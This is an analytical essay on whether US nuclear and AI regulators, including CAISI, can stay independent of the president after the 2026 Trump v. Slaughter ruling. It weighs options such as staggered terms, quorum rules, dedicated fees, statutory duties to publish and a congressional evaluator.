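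No serious accident has happened so far, but that is almost no evidence either way. The United States has about 95 commercial reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that damages its core, the chance of two years without such an accident at any of them is about 98%. If weaker oversight tripled the risk, the chance would still be about 94%. Most of the new designs haven't operated commercially, and the NRC is still changing its rules. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported another broad proposal in September. Inspections are an earlier sign to watch, and draft rules would cut the time spent inspecting emergency preparations by 56%.

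### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump fired Hanson in 2025, the main precedent was against the dismissal. In 1933, President Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to resign because their minds did not "go along together" on policy. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute that protected him, reasoning that Congress could shield FTC members from the president because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress used similar wording to protect the leaders of dozens of agencies, including the NRC.

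The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic FTC commissioner without giving any of the reasons the statute required. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that making binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing companies are executive powers. He reasoned that officials who use these powers must answer to the president, so the president may dismiss them at will.

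The decision formally covered only the FTC. Ari Peskoe, a Harvard lawyer quoted in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), notes that the Court did not expressly end the protections at the federal energy regulator. But the NRC also writes rules and punishes companies that break them, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor named it in her dissent as an agency likely to lose its independence. Hanson's dismissal would probably survive a challenge now.

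Roberts also argued that if one president controls the regulators, voters know whom to blame. He added that agencies protected from the president often become more obedient to Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission's history partly supports this, since the congressional committee that supervised it pressed hard for more reactors. But voters can punish a president only for decisions they know about, and only after those decisions are made. That is little help if a regulator quietly approves a dangerous reactor or model and the harm comes years later.

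It is fairly clear that under the ruling, Congress could create an AI commission with five members and six-year terms, but a president could dismiss any member who refused to approve a model. The main AI bills of 2026 would put the regulator under a cabinet secretary, whom presidents could already dismiss, so the ruling affects those bills little. It mostly prevents Congress from creating a more independent regulator, whose members would be protected from such dismissals.

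Congress probably can't copy the Federal Reserve either, because an AI agency would lack its history. On the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the Court ruled against Trump's removal of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling that Trump had not let her answer the charges against her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court let the governors keep their protection against removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic.

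An evaluator that only reports may have a better chance of staying independent. In a part of the opinion that five justices joined, Roberts distinguished executive powers from those "of an investigative and informative nature", which an office may use to help Congress. A body that tested models and published the results, with no power over the models' release, might fit that description, though the Court did not discuss such a case. The nearest existing example is the National Transportation Safety Board, and Trump dismissed one of its members in May 2025. The Board also hears pilots' appeals, so it might count as executive.

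### CAISI's director, budget and reporting line

CAISI has none of the NRC's statutory protections. It is part of NIST, in a department that promotes American business, and no law establishes it or specifies who must run it.

The administration removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI in April 2026. Khanna wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also run CAISI. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

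That story put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer's figure of $15 million includes part of a loan. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

It is harder to say who gives CAISI its instructions. Reuters, relaying The Information, reported in October that Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to manage the centre with him. The administration was then planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, but in November the Associated Press's sources described only an informal request to report to an office there.

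Critics fear that the White House will have the centre soften its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that these jobs would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Supporters of the change expect that being close to Trump will bring the centre attention and money.

Both sides could be right, since the same adviser might read CAISI's reports closely and also press for changes to them. If the White House wanted only to give the centre influence, it could grant it a right to brief decision-makers and leave its findings alone. The present arrangement is worse than an official transfer would be because it is informal. Kratsios and Cairncross both hold posts that need Senate confirmation, so if they formally ran CAISI, a committee could summon them and ask what they had changed. When staff report informally, the White House and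 the Commerce Department can each say the other was in charge.

### Devices that might last longer

After *Slaughter*, a fixed term no longer guarantees that an official will serve all of it. It can still make a dismissal more noticeable, and staggered terms stop a president from replacing a whole commission just by waiting a year. If Congress also required the Senate to confirm CAISI's director, federal vacancies law would normally limit an acting director to 210 days, with extra time while a nomination is pending. The Senate could then ask nominees what they would do if the White House wanted a finding changed.

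The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also set a quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part in a decision) or require more than a bare majority. Suppose an AI commission had five members, with no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act. The president's party could not act alone. If the president fired the two opposition members, the other three could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

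The effect of that deadlock would depend on whether developers needed approval before releasing a model. If they did, a paralysed commission would keep every new model off the market, which would give the president a strong reason to fill the seats. If developers could release anything the commission hadn't blocked, a paralysed commission couldn't stop any release, and a president who wanted no regulation could achieve that by dismissing commissioners and leaving their seats empty.

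Separate funding protects an agency from Congress better than from a president. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but the White House now reviews the annual rule that sets those fees. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The next year Russell Vought, Trump's choice as acting head, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment. A fee on AI developers could still free CAISI from depending on $10 million and a loan. But the law would need to set the amount and how CAISI must spend it, so that a hostile director could not refuse the money.

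A duty to publish looks more durable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. No statute required CAISI to publish reports, so in June 2026 officials could tell it to pause them, and Senator Ted Budd could only ask the officials to reconsider. A statute could require CAISI to publish the model's name, the tests and the scores within 30 days of each evaluation. Anything that would help an attacker could go in a classified annex.

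Somebody would have to enforce that duty to publish, and a president's own lawyers might not. The Freedom of Information Act lets people sue an agency that refuses their request for records, and Congress could give the public a similar right to sue for CAISI's reports. Even then, officials could delay publication in court for months, or avoid creating a record by not running a test. The duty would therefore also need to cover which models CAISI must test.

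If there are several evaluators, a president has to silence more than one. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose predecessors warned about the Fermi reactor, has had a statutory role since 1957. In Executive Order 14300, Trump told the NRC to reduce the committee's work to the legal minimum, but he couldn't abolish the committee. Patteson (2026) reports in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* that supporters of faster licensing turned to Congress in July with a bill to scale down the committee's reviews. Democrats were able to object publicly before the bill could become law, which they had no chance to do with Hanson's email.

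Having several evaluators adds less protection if they all answer to the president. CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories could test the same model, but one White House instruction could stop all three from publishing their results. State governments and the British institute don't answer to the president, but developers can refuse to give them a model, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold one from the British.

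Congress could also create an evaluator of its own. It already has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The president can't dismiss the office's head, who serves for 15 years, and *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to set up agencies that help it with its own work. Such an evaluator could test models and report to committees, but it could not decide who may use the models, because that would be an executive power. It would also need developers to supply their models and the NSA to share its classified benchmark. The executive branch could withhold the benchmark, and Congress might have to fight for it in court or through the budget.
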